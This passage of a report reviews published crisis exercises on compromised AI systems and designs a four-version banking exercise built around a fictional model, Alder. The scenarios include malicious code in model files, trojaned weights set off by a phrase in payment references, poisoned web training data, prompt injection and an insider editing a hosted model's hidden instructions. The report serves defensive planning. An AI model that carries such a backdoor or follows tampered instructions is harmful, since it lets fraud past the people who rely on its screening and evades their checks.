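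Malicious code can enable the other vectors. If it steals a developer's upload password, the attacker can replace the weights that the developer publishes. If it steals a provider's cloud keys, the attacker may be able to change the hosted model. In either case, responders have to revoke the stolen credentials before replacing the compromised model, or the attacker can restore the bad version.

Agents give attackers more places to hide a compromise outside the four vectors, such as stored notes and add-on tools. In a scenario Matsuoka invented, an instruction lies dormant in an add-on or shared memory until an ordinary-looking email activates it. Deleting the email doesn't remove the stored instruction, replacing the model doesn't remove the add-on, and restoring from a backup may bring the instruction back. His review of evidence up to 5 August 2026 found no public case of the whole chain,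 though researchers had demonstrated the separate parts.

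## What published exercises have done with these scenarios

Cyber agencies in the United States and France have run crisis exercises about compromised AI systems and published the scenarios, both of which include poisoned training data. The writers had no measured case of such poisoning being discovered, so they had to invent how a discovery would unfold.

### Three weeks in four hours

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through a scripted incident without touching real systems. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a consortium of public and private organisations, ran the exercise. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) reports that more than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour session. In the scenario,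 hackers get past an AI tool that an organisation has customised to protect its email.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the scenario among its public resources. Four dates matter most for comparing it with the evidence:

| Scenario day | What the players learn |
|---|---|
| 4 | Phishing emails, which try to trick staff into giving up passwords or opening malware, are getting through a newly fine-tuned filter |
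| 8 | Which dataset was poisoned |
| 9 | A model the organisation downloaded contained malicious code |
| 21 | The organisation has shut off the filter |

If the four hours were spread evenly, the players would have about 11 minutes for each of the 21 days. They can discuss whom to call, but they never spend a week unsure whether anything is wrong.

The gap between day 8 and day 21 deserves more attention than it may get at that speed. If the organisation receives 10,000 emails a day and keeps the filter running until day 21, the filter handles 170,000 messages after the first phishing email gets through, about 130,000 of them after the organisation knows which dataset was poisoned. (It may have shut off the filter earlier and only reported it on day 21.) The decision to shut it off is difficult because a filter that misses some phishing still stops other attacks, so removing it without a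 replacement could let in more malicious email than leaving it on.

### Could investigators name the dataset in four days?

The scenario has investigators naming a dataset four days after the first phishing emails but doesn't explain how they identified it. That speed is plausible for a newly fine-tuned filter, because the organisation did the training itself and should still have the data, and it can use the missed emails as test cases.

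Investigators could start by running the previous version of the filter on those emails. If the old version stops them and the new one doesn't, the fine-tuning is the most likely cause. If the organisation used three datasets, it could retrain the filter three times, leaving out a different one each time, and see which version stops the emails again. A small filter might take hours to train, so four days would be enough. The test could still fail if two of the datasets contained similar poisoned data, because leaving out either one would not fix the filter.

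It is harder to show that somebody poisoned the dataset deliberately. Accidentally mislabelled emails could produce the same weakness, and investigators would have to find the bad examples and trace who supplied them. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm even an accidental bug in Claude Code. If the poisoning had happened during pretraining, the organisation would usually have had no data to search.

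The order of the two discoveries is also odd, because the players hear about the poisoned data a day before the malicious code. A careful organisation would have scanned the model for malware before using it, without waiting for a phishing email to prompt the check. The first finding may have made investigators check everything else the organisation had downloaded, or the writers may have wanted to add a second problem once the players had dealt with the first.

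Either would be reasonable in an exercise about cooperation. CISA wanted to explore how companies and government share information during an AI incident and where their response plans need work. The players could not have discussed that if they had spent the session stuck on the cause. The four days keep the story moving, and a planner should not reuse them as an estimate of detection time.

The quick answer does remove one useful decision for the players by day 8. An organisation that only suspects a public dataset is compromised has to choose between warning the dataset's other users early, perhaps wrongly, and waiting for proof while they keep training on it.

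CISA later ran a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to test a draft playbook for cooperation during AI incidents. CISA lists no scenario for that exercise.

### An airport evacuated in an afternoon

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a larger exercise on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) counts 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies. A separate summary gives 250 participants, probably because it includes the 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI put the players in mixed groups in several crisis rooms, each led by one specialist in crisis management and one in AI security. The players received the news in stages and discussed 11 set questions.

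In the story, a fictional company supplies two kinds of AI model. One is a widely used open-source office assistant with a flaw that researchers have published. Opportunistic criminals exploit the flaw with prompt injection, which means giving a model text that contains instructions for it to follow. They steal confidential information from several firms, including a fictional finance company, blackmail some of the victims and publish some of the data.

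The other model is proprietary, and the supplier adapts it for particular customers. According to ANSSI's slides for facilitators, an attacker working for a state gets into the supplier's systems, moves through them and poisons the model's training data. The target is a fictional airport that uses the model to analyse its surveillance video. Once the model is running there, a certain symbol in an image triggers the backdoor. The system behaves erratically and raises a false alarm, and the airport is eventually evacuated. In the slides, the story runs from 2:30 to 5:00 p.m.

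By breaking in, this attacker can place poisoned examples directly in the training data and choose a model meant for a particular customer, whereas someone who posts poisoned comments on the web has to hope a crawler collects them. The attack also fits the evidence that a rare trigger harms only the organisations that receive it, since the symbol has to appear in front of the airport's cameras.

Neither half of the story tests a compromised shared model across a sector. Many firms use the office assistant, but the attackers exploit an existing weakness in it rather than altering it. Someone has altered the video model, but it harms only one airport. ANSSI could have combined the two by having the supplier sell the poisoned model to five airports. The players would then have had to decide whether the other four should switch off their cameras' AI because of one false alarm.

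### How the story hides the months before the alarm

Security teams call the time an intruder goes unnoticed the dwell time. ANSSI's slides place the attacker's work at the supplier in "concealed time", before the exercise starts, and ANSSI warns facilitators not to give the slides to players. The slides don't date the poisoning, and the exercise would have gone the same way whether the dwell time was three weeks or three years.

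A planner therefore can't work out the time to detect. The first visible effect and the first report both happen during play, but the date of the compromise is missing. The storyline also has no step at which anyone traces the false alarm to the poisoned data, although some players might have guessed the cause. An exercise designed this way can show how quickly people react to an evacuation, but not how long they would have used a poisoned model without knowing.

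Hiding the earlier intrusion at the start is realistic, since a real airport wouldn't know about it either. The players miss something only if nobody reveals the date later. Suppose the supplier had trained the model 13 months before the alarm and the airport kept its video logs for 90 days. If investigators learned the date at 4:30, they would realise they could no longer check whether the symbol had appeared during the first ten months, and they would have to ask whether the system had ignored a real threat in that time.

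The supplier would also need to know which models it had trained since the break-in and which customers had received them, and it might not have kept that data. A single message giving the date of the break-in would raise these questions without lengthening the exercise.

### What the Paris players concluded

ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* summarises the players' answers to the 11 questions. The answers are expert opinions from a discussion, and ANSSI did not time anyone or test any equipment, but several match the findings of the laboratory studies.

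The players expected difficulty in working out exactly what sets off a fault, such as a word, a phrase or some other input, and thought this would make it harder to warn others and repair the model. They also noted that an updated model can disrupt the fine-tuning that customers have added. They suggested three alternatives to an ordinary software patch:

- The supplier strengthens the filters around the model and leaves the weights alone.
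- Customers temporarily switch to a corrected version of the underlying model, if one exists.
- The supplier adjusts some of the weights and tells customers how to apply the change.

Stronger filters are the quickest of these fixes and suit the office assistant, whose flaw is public. They would help the airport less because it doesn't know which symbol to block. The airport would do better to switch models, though a corrected one might take months to arrive, and adjusting the weights may not remove the whole backdoor.

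The players also said that attacks are harder to tell from malfunctions in AI than in ordinary software. They wanted teams of cyber, AI, business and legal staff to investigate together. That is sensible for an airport with a false alarm, because security staff might look for an intruder in the camera network while the engineers who run the model look for a lighting problem. Neither group would think that a symbol on somebody's jacket had caused the alarm.

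As a first response, most players recommended disconnecting the affected system from the internet but leaving it switched on, which preserves evidence. This works for a model running on the airport's own machines. A bank that calls a hosted model has no such machine to preserve, so it would have to save its own logs and ask the provider to keep the rest.

ANSSI's main report adds two forms of monitoring. One tracks changes such as a drift in the false positive rate, and the other records the model's written reasoning for investigators to review later. Neither would have given the airport much warning, because a single false alarm barely changes the false positive rate of a system that raises several every day, and a video model may not write out any reasoning to record.

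The players' summary contradicts itself on crisis plans. It opens with a call for a substantial overhaul rather than a simple adaptation, then concludes that existing plans need only take proper account of AI. The different rooms may have disagreed. The conclusion is more convincing, since most of the measures the players listed, including manual replacement procedures and a list of suppliers, are already standard practice. But a plan that treats restored service as the end of the incident would need to change to handle a compromised model.

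ANSSI has published the exercise as a free kit in English, with the scenario, the questions and separate files for players and facilitators. A hospital group or an insurers' association could adapt it at little cost.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's three scenarios

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) presents three hypothetical scenarios for discussion, without estimating how likely they are. In all three, attackers use powerful AI models to break into financial firms, but no one tampers with a model that the firms use.

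In the first, criminals use such models against smaller banks, crypto firms and other financial companies. One bank fails and several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage. Customers move their money to larger banks, rating agencies downgrade the smaller ones and investors demand a higher return for the risk. These effects spread to firms that nobody has attacked. The US and French stories end well before this stage, so an exercise for insurers or banks could include it.

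In the second, an espionage scenario, intelligence services have a hidden presence in most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. The larger banks notice anomalies but generally put them down to system noise, while the central banks remain convinced that their systems haven't been breached. A sector with a trojaned model could make the same mistakes.

In the third, a state gets hold of a fully working model and uses it to attack payment, clearing and settlement systems, alongside a disinformation campaign. It then leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join in. The model is stolen and spread, but it works as its developer intended.

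Outside the scenarios, the ESRB notes that financial firms depend on a small number of AI providers, and that a flaw in a supplier's technology or an open-source library could lead to a widespread supply-chain compromise. How far it spread would depend on that supplier's market share. EU rules require many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the register may omit dependencies further down the chain. A bank could list the vendor of its claims software but have no record of the open-weight model inside it.

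In the first scenario, the ESRB's, EU firms have no authorised access to the most powerful models, so some test unsanctioned ones to defend themselves. With a small change, this would become a compromised-model scenario, in which one of those unsanctioned models comes from an attacker who has already put a backdoor in it.

The report also describes a real event in which Anthropic, citing US export controls, suspended access to its latest models for every customer in a restricted programme for cyber defenders. Nobody had altered the models. Any firm that depended on one faced an outage that engineers could not fix, because the cause was legal.

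### Other exercises, and the missing provider

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In each one, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The attackers misuse the model, as in the ESRB's scenarios.

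Larger exercises show that a sector-wide rehearsal is practical, although their main subject isn't AI. ANSSI's *REMPAR25* (2025) describes a French exercise on 18 September 2025 with more than 5,000 participants from 1,000 organisations. All faced the same scenario, in which attackers compromised a widely used application through a third party. Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet addresses, explains that players received short messages throughout the day and that local organisers could rewrite them. In one message, an employee offered to buy a new computer at a supermarket. In another, a supposed security company asked to be let into the data centre.

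That format would suit a shared-model scenario better than a single crisis room would. The organisers could send every firm the same compromised model but give only some of them the trigger, so firms without symptoms would have to decide whether to trust a warning from firms that had them.

The EU also ran an exercise on cyberattacks against rail networks and ports, with more than 5,000 participants. Agence Europe's *EU tests cybersecurity reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks* describes a ransomware attack on transport authorities and ticketing services, followed by a leak of passenger data. Ransomware, like an outage, is obvious to the organisations it hits.

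| Exercise | Vector | What sets off the harm | Organisations harmed | Time to discovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Poisoned data, and malicious code in a downloaded model | Phishing emails reach the filter | One | Four days from the first phishing emails to the named dataset, five to the code | Filter shut off, reported on day 21 |
| Paris, office assistant | None of the four: attackers exploit a public flaw | Prompt injection | Several | Flaw already public when play starts | Players discuss it |
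| Paris, airport | Poisoned data, planted by an intruder at the supplier | A symbol in an image | One | Unknown: no date for the poisoning | Players discuss it |
| ESRB, three scenarios | None of the four: attackers use AI as a tool | Attackers choose when to strike | Many | Varies: the large banks in the espionage story never recognise the intrusion | No effective remedy |
| RAND Europe, 2026 | None of the four: criminals misuse a model | Criminals use the model at scale | Not specified | Not specified | Officials discuss it as ministers |

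No story in the table includes provider-side tampering with a hosted model, or a model that an attacker has trained with a backdoor and passed on. The Paris airport story comes closest to provider-side tampering because the attacker breaks into the supplier, but the attacker poisons training data and the finished model runs at the airport. The table is not a survey of exercises by financial, health and energy authorities. Any of them may have rehearsed provider-side tampering, so a planner should ask its own regulator before assuming that nobody has.

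The gap matters because a hosted model would change the players' options. The organisation in the US story can shut off its own filter, and the airport can disconnect its own cameras. Customers of a tampered hosted model can stop sending requests, but they have to rely on the provider to repair it. An exercise on that vector therefore needs someone, preferably from a real provider, to play the provider, who can be slow to answer and reluctant to admit a fault.

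## One sector exercise written four ways

The published exercises differ in sector, harm and vector, so a planner can't tell which difference made a scenario hard. Writing one exercise four times and changing only the vector would show the vector's effect. The banks, model and losses in this exercise are hypothetical.

In 2024 the Bank of England varied a single scenario in a similar way, asking firms to model a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. Those variations changed how much the firms knew and how long the attack lasted, while the four versions of this exercise change the cause.

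### The banks, the model and the harm

Twenty banks use AI assistants to screen payments. Each assistant reads 10,000 payments a day and either releases a payment or holds it for a member of staff. All the assistants are built on Alder, a fictional open-weight model with 7 billion parameters.

| Banks | How they run Alder |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | An exact copy of a compressed file from a repackager |
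| 8 to 12 | A derivative that each bank fine-tuned from that file |
| 13 to 20 | The version that Alder's developer hosts |

If a bank switches its assistant off, older software and staff can check 4,000 payments a day, and the other 6,000 have to wait.

In every version, a criminal group gets payments past the screening at five banks. The group starts five days before play and takes 12 payments a day from each bank, averaging €40,000 each. The banks have lost €12 million when play begins, and each further day costs them another €2.4 million. The five banks differ between versions because a vector can harm only the banks it reaches.

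Planners usually want a scenario that is "severe but plausible", a phrase in the Bank of England's findings from a voluntary test in 2022. In that test, an attacker helped by a malicious insider tried to redirect payments by changing payee details at two firms at once, according to Financial Institutions News (2023). The Alder exercise is more severe, with five victims. It is harder to judge whether it is plausible, because nobody has publicly documented any of the four attacks on a bank's screening model. Each timeline therefore separates durations supported by some evidence from those the planner chose.

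The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), recommends telling players the "state of the world", meaning what happened in the days or weeks before the scenario starts. Here the control group, the team that runs the exercise, tells players only what a real bank would know, such as which file it runs. Day 0 is the first day of play.

### Malicious code: isolate the machines and replace the keys

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it | Basis for the timing |
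|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | Attackers take over the repackager's account and replace the Alder file with one that copies passwords and keys when a server opens it. Banks 1 to 7 fetch it automatically | Control group | Planner's choice |
| −5 | Criminals use keys from five of those banks to add their own accounts to the lists of trusted payees that the assistants consult | Control group | Planner's choice |
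| 0 | Someone uses a key from Bank 3's payment server at an unfamiliar address | Bank 3's security team | Planner's choice: no one has timed discovery at a victim firm |
| 1 | The hub withdraws the file and publishes its hash | All banks | Evidence: the earliest malicious GGUF models in November 2026 stayed online for five to seven days |
| 2 | Bank 3 finds a file with that hash on its payment server | Bank 3 | Planner's choice |
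| 3 | An engineer at Bank 10 remembers opening the new file on a test machine to compare it with the old one | Bank 10 | Planner's choice |

The first sign reaches security staff, who may not know that the server runs an AI model. Payments staff see nothing odd, since Alder is working properly. It releases the criminals' payments because the accounts are marked as safe on the bank's own list. Bank 3 can name the cause on day 2, but it still doesn't know which keys the attackers copied or where they have used them.

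The decision comes on day 2, a Thursday, with salaries due to go out on Friday. Disconnecting the server stops the malicious code but does not revoke the keys that the attackers already hold. One of those keys also runs the bank's card system, so replacing it that night would stop card payments for several hours. The ESRB describes a similar trade-off in incident response generally, between giving attackers more time inside a system and risking an interruption by reacting at once.

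Bank 3 could replace the payment keys tonight and the shared key on Saturday, or it could replace everything tonight and warn its card customers. Replacing every key on Saturday would let 24 more payments through, worth nearly €1 million. ENISA advises planners against decisions that are obvious, binary or without real consequences. The salary date gives this decision a consequence, because without it the players would replace every key immediately.

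To recover, each exposed bank has to rebuild its servers, replace its keys and remove the criminals' accounts from its list of trusted payees. Bank 10 has to do the same for a test machine that isn't on any inventory.

### Trojaned weights: withdraw a model that passes every test

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 | Banks 1 to 12 install a copy of Alder whose weights an attacker has trojaned at the repackager | Control group | Planner's choice |
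| −5 | Criminals begin putting an odd phrase in the reference line of their payments | Control group | Planner's choice |
| 0 | Customers of Bank 2 report fraud. The assistant's notes on the payments read normally | Bank 2's fraud team | Planner's choice |
| 1 | Bank 9's weekly report praises its assistant for holding 240 payments from one clumsy fraudster | Bank 9 | Calculated from a laboratory result |
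| 3 | Bank 2 retypes the disputed payments without the reference lines, and the assistant holds them all | Bank 2 | Planner's choice |
| 5 | Alder's benchmark score is normal and a backdoor scan finds nothing | Bank 2 and the regulator | Planner's choice: laboratories have recorded both results but not how long a bank would take to get them |
| 14 | An investigator finds the same phrase in the payments at Banks 2 and 9 | All banks | Planner's choice |

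Bank 9 has the best clue, a queue of held payments, but sees it as good news. It runs a fine-tuned derivative in which the backdoor works only 20% of the time, the rate Zhan and colleagues measured in a coding agent of the same size. The criminals must therefore send Bank 9 about 60 payments a day to get 12 through, and its assistant holds the other 48. After five days, the queue contains 240 payments with the same strange wording.

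Bank 2 runs an exact copy, which releases every triggered payment and leaves no such pile. If the two banks compared cases on day 1, they could identify the cause 13 days before the day 14 message. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's exercise doctrine, calls this kind of message a contingency inject, which controllers send only when the players haven't taken an expected step.

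On day 5 the regulator asks Bank 2 whether it should warn the other banks. Every bank that runs the repackager's file then has to decide whether to withdraw it. The evidence against the file is weak. If all 12 banks withdrew it, 72,000 payments a day would be delayed, or 1,200 for every fraudulent one stopped. If none did, the banks would lose another €21.6 million by day 14.

Players can also choose something in between, such as having staff check every released payment above €25,000. Whatever they choose, the banks can hinder one another. Suppose six of the 12 rely on the same contractor for half of their manual checks, and the contractor can serve only two banks at a time. If all 12 withdraw on the same morning, four of the six lose 2,000 checks a day each, and the queue grows by 80,000 a day instead of 72,000. According to Financial Institutions News, one lesson of the 2022 test was that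 firms should consider how their actions affect others. In this exercise, the banks could agree that those already losing money get the contractor's reviewers first.

Once investigators know the phrase, they can try it on the developer's hosted version. That version still holds the payments, so the fault is in the repackager's copy. Banks 1 to 7 can switch to the original weights. Banks 8 to 12 have to repeat their fine-tuning, which the planner sets at 60 days. Bank 11 then discovers that it didn't keep its training data.

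### Poisoned data: choose a substitute that may share the fault

| Time | What happens | Who learns of it | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month −14 | Criminals plant text on public websites | Control group | Planner's choice |
| Months −9 to −4 | Alder's developer trains on the text and releases the model, and all 20 banks adopt it | Control group | Planner's choice |
| Day −5 | Criminals begin naming a popular invoicing program in their payments | Control group | Planner's choice |
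| Day 0 | Fraud reports from Banks 2, 6, 9, 14 and 17 list the same receiving accounts | The operator of the payment network | Planner's choice |
| Day 2 | The repackager and the developer confirm that their files are intact | All banks | Planner's choice |
| Day 4 | The maker of the invoicing program denies a breach | All banks | Planner's choice |
| Day 9 | The developer reproduces the fault in its original weights | All banks | Planner's choice |
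| Day 10 | The developer estimates 90 days for a retrained model | All banks | Planner's choice |
| Day 11 | Birch, a rival model, releases 2 of 50 fraudulent payments that name the program | Bank 14 | Planner's choice |

Every duration here is an assumption, because no one has timed a real case. The trigger is based on work by Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned agents responded to a company's name.

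The network operator sees the first sign, because no bank can see that the receiving accounts match. The victims use both supply routes, so neither the repackager nor the hosted service looks responsible. The only visible link between the payments is the invoicing program, so its maker becomes the main suspect and spends five days defending itself.

The hard decision is about Birch. If its usual error rate on fraudulent payments is 3%, the chance of two or more releases in 50 tests is:

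1 − 0.97⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.03 × 0.97⁴⁹ ≈ 0.44

An unaffected Birch would therefore do this badly nearly half the time, so the result could easily be luck and is a weak basis for choosing a substitute. Bank 14 can learn more by running the same payments with the program's name removed, and by running a larger trial. In 500 tests, ordinary errors would produce about 15 releases, compared with about 40 if the name raised the rate to 8%.

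Birch's developer won't disclose its training data. Alder's previous release is also available, but Alder's developer can't yet say whether it was trained on the same text. Some players may notice that they can keep Alder and hold only the payments that include the program's name. If 3% of payments do, staff at each bank would have 300 extra payments to check a day, well within the 4,000 they can handle. The control group can respond on day 13 with a fraudulent payment that gets through even though the name is misspelled. This fits the finding that parts of a trigger often work.

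The banks can only limit the damage until the retrained model arrives and fixes the problem. The exercise should include part of that wait, because staff will tire of the extra checks and someone will propose relaxing the rule.

### Provider-side tampering: trust the provider or cut it off

| Day | What happens | Who learns of it | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | An employee of Alder's developer edits the hidden instructions for five of the eight hosted banks, so that their assistants release payments to certain accounts | Control group | Planner's choice |
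| 0 | Bank 14 finds a released payment to an account that its own staff had marked as suspicious | Bank 14's fraud team | Planner's choice |
| 1 | The provider's help desk reports no fault | Bank 14 | Planner's choice |
| 5 | The answers return to normal without an announcement | The five victims, if they are checking | Evidence: recorded detection ranges from hours to about a month |
| 6 | The provider announces that it has "resolved an issue affecting some customers" | All banks | Planner's choice |
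| 18 | The provider names the cause and lists the affected requests | The eight hosted banks | Evidence: Anthropic's first routing fix in 2025 came 13 days before its full explanation |

Between days 6 and 18, Bank 14 can't tell whether the provider repaired an accident, caught an insider or changed something unrelated. Alder's weights are public, so Bank 14 can check against another copy. Bank 1, in the control group, runs its own and can put the 60 disputed payments through it, but only if Bank 14 asks. Bank 1's assistant holds all 60. Compression can change a model's answers a little, but it can't turn 60 releases into 60 holds, so the fault must lie in the provider's systems.

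On day 6 the eight banks decide whether to rely on the provider's assurance. Cutting off the provider would delay 48,000 payments a day, almost a quarter of the sector's total, to guard against a fault that may already be gone. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once.

The banks can keep part of the connection. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, one lesson from 2024 is that firms need to understand what it involves to disconnect from the infrastructure they use to settle trades and payments, so that they can keep the connections whose risk is acceptable. A bank could apply the same idea to an AI provider by using it only for small payments. The bank could also install its own copy of Alder, which the planner assumes would take three weeks.

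Players who stay should say what evidence they want. The provider's record of changes to the hidden instructions would be more useful than another assurance. On day 7 the regulator asks Bank 14 which past payments it will recheck, but the bank doesn't yet know when the tampering began. The provider's list makes the recheck short on day 18, but until then the bank would have to recheck 10,000 payments for every day it goes back.

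The Bank of England's current test, launched in April 2026, covers disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties. The Bank plans to publish findings in summer 2027. The test's short public description doesn't include a provider that stays online but gives altered answers, so a planner who wants to rehearse that may have to write the scenario separately.

### Compressing time

The poisoned-data version runs for 100 days from the first report to the retrained model. If those days were spread evenly over six hours of play, each would last 3.6 minutes. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* calls for scenario times that are as realistic as possible and based on expert advice. A planner can follow this guidance by playing a few short periods slowly and skipping the time between them.

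One workable plan has three 90-minute sessions, covering the first reports, the main decision and a day late in the recovery. Before each jump forward in time, every bank writes down which assistant is running and who checks what it releases. The control group works out the result during a break and tells the players when they return. For example, if the five victims in the trojaned-weights version leave their assistants on from day 5 to day 14, another 540 fraudulent payments go through.

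Everyone needs to know the scenario date, and observers should log it alongside the real time. ENISA allows controllers to speed up or slow down the injects as players respond, but changing the pace in one room makes that room harder to compare with the others.

The same people shouldn't play all four versions, since by the second they would know to suspect the model. If each bank sends two people to each of four rooms, 160 people can play every version on the same day. Running the rooms in parallel also saves preparation time. ENISA offers a rough formula, in months:

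preparation = 6 + (days of play × complexity × groups involved) / planners' experience

The last three quantities are scores from 1 to 5. With complexity and experience both at 3 and five groups, one day of play needs 11 months. Four separate days would need 26 months. Parallel rooms are more complex to run, but even with complexity at 4 the formula gives about 13 months. But a difference between rooms may come from the people in them.

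### What each bank hears, and what the control group reveals

*Hacking Healthcare* (2025), from Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for health organisations, quotes ENISA's description of cyber stress tests as mostly desk-based questionnaires that each organisation fills in independently. That method suits the preparation for the Alder exercise, because the organisers can use a questionnaire before play begins to ask every real bank which models it runs and where the files came from. The EU's registers of technology suppliers are no substitute, partly because some financial institutions are exempt from keeping a register, as the ESRB notes.

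But a questionnaire would not bring Banks 2 and 9 together. To do that, the planner has to give the banks different facts and let them talk. Each inject should list its recipients, and an observer should record when its content first reaches another bank. Players might assume that everyone has the same messages unless the facilitator tells them otherwise at the start.

The choice of banks matters as much as the choice of messages. ENISA's handbook on stress testing, *Putting EU resilience to the test*, warns that the number and type of organisations tested can affect the results. A planner who invited only Banks 1 to 12 would find no harm in the provider version, and one who invited only Banks 13 to 20 would find none in the malicious code and trojaned weights versions.

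Controllers will get questions that the script doesn't cover. A simple rule is to answer only with what someone could have known on that scenario date, after the delay that a real reply would take. If Bank 5 asks for a log, it gets the log if it kept one. A question to the provider goes to whoever plays the provider, who can take a day of scenario time to answer. A written set of fixed facts, which the US doctrine calls "ground truth", keeps controllers in different rooms from giving conflicting answers about, for example, whether Bank 5 kept its logs.

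ENISA wants facilitators to decide before play when they will intervene and when they will let players struggle. In the trojaned-weights version, the facilitator should let players spend an hour suspecting Bank 2's staff, because a real bank might do the same. If they still haven't considered the model by day 14, the facilitator uses the contingency inject to get the session back on track, and the observers record that the players needed it.

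Every message should be marked as part of an exercise. The model's name is also invented, because a leaked warning about a real model could make a real bank switch it off.

### A false alarm

If the exercise included no false alarm, a sector that withdrew Alder at the first odd payment would do well in every version where the model is at fault. Players could wrongly learn that switching it off is always right, even though doing so would force banks to delay 120,000 payments a day.

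All four versions therefore include the same problem, which is unrelated to Alder. On day 1, Bank 18 reports that its assistant released 40 suspicious payments overnight. A manager had raised the amount below which the bank releases payments without a check, and anyone who asks can see this in the bank's change log.

The alarm is most useful in the provider version, where Bank 18 is a customer of the hosted service and its complaint appears to confirm Bank 14's. Once someone finds the manager's change, the other banks may also dismiss Bank 14's true report because it resembled Bank 18's false one. Observers should record how long the players take to rule out Bank 18's case and how many banks withdraw Alder because of it.

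### Scores that fit the vector

The obvious score for the exercise is recovery time, measured from day 0 until the sector declares that a sound assistant is back in normal service. The table shows how this score behaves, using invented results for a careful sector and a careless one playing each version.

| Version | Recovery time, careful | Recovery time, careless | A better score | Careful | Careless |
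|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | 4 days | 2 days | Day the last stolen key stops working | 4 | 11 |
| Trojaned weights | 74 days | 20 days | Banks with a compromised copy or derivative that the sector finds, out of 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Poisoned data | 100 days | 100 days | Share of payments naming the program that staff check while waiting | 100% | 0% |
| Provider-side tampering | 5 days | 5 days | Day the victims trace the fault to the provider | 3 | 18 |

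The careful sector never scores better than the careless one on recovery time. In the malicious-code version, the careless sector scores better because it restores its servers quickly and leaves the stolen keys in use. At 12 fraudulent payments a day, each of its victim banks loses about €5.3 million by day 11, compared with €1.9 million at a careful bank. In the trojaned-weights version, the careless sector replaces the seven exact copies and declares the incident over while five derivatives are still running.

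In the other two versions, the developer or provider sets the recovery date, so both sectors get the same result. A bank that traced the fault in three days recovers on day 5, and so does a bank that never noticed it. Comparing recovery times across the versions would also suggest that the sector copes 20 times better with a tampered provider than with poisoned data, even though the planner and the supplier chose both numbers.

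ENISA's example of a detection score needs a similar adjustment. For a phishing exercise, it measures the time from sending the email to the first participant's report. The equivalent for Alder is the time from compromise to first report, which is five days for provider-side tampering, six for malicious code, 90 for trojaned weights and about 14 months for poisoned data. The planner set all four times before play began, so players can influence only the time from the first report to naming the cause. Even that time needs careful interpretation when the script eventually reveals the cause.

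A fair way to score attribution is to date each clue and record the one after which the players name the model. In the trojaned-weights version, players who work it out from Bank 9's held payments score one day, while players who need the contingency inject score 14 days. If players name the model earlier than scripted, controllers should note the time and let play continue under the US doctrine.

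Counting copies is easier in an exercise than in real life because the control group knows the true total. Suppose that in the malicious-code version, Banks 1 to 7 each opened the file on three servers. Including the test machine at Bank 10, the total is 22 machines. If the sector finds only the 21 servers, it has missed the test machine, which matters most.

The exercise should report the number of payments delayed as well as the share that the fallback checks. In the poisoned-data version, a bank that switches Alder off can check only 40% of its payments, and after 90 days 540,000 are waiting. If the bank instead sends staff only the payments that name the invoicing program, it covers all of the known risk and delays almost no payments.

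The Bank of England's 2022 test was exploratory and had no pass mark, and the Alder scores are best treated the same way. The 12 payments a day and the 4,000 manual checks are invented figures, so a bank's total means little by itself. The scores become useful when the same banks repeat the exercise a year later, with a different trigger and a different Bank 9, and find the compromised copies sooner.
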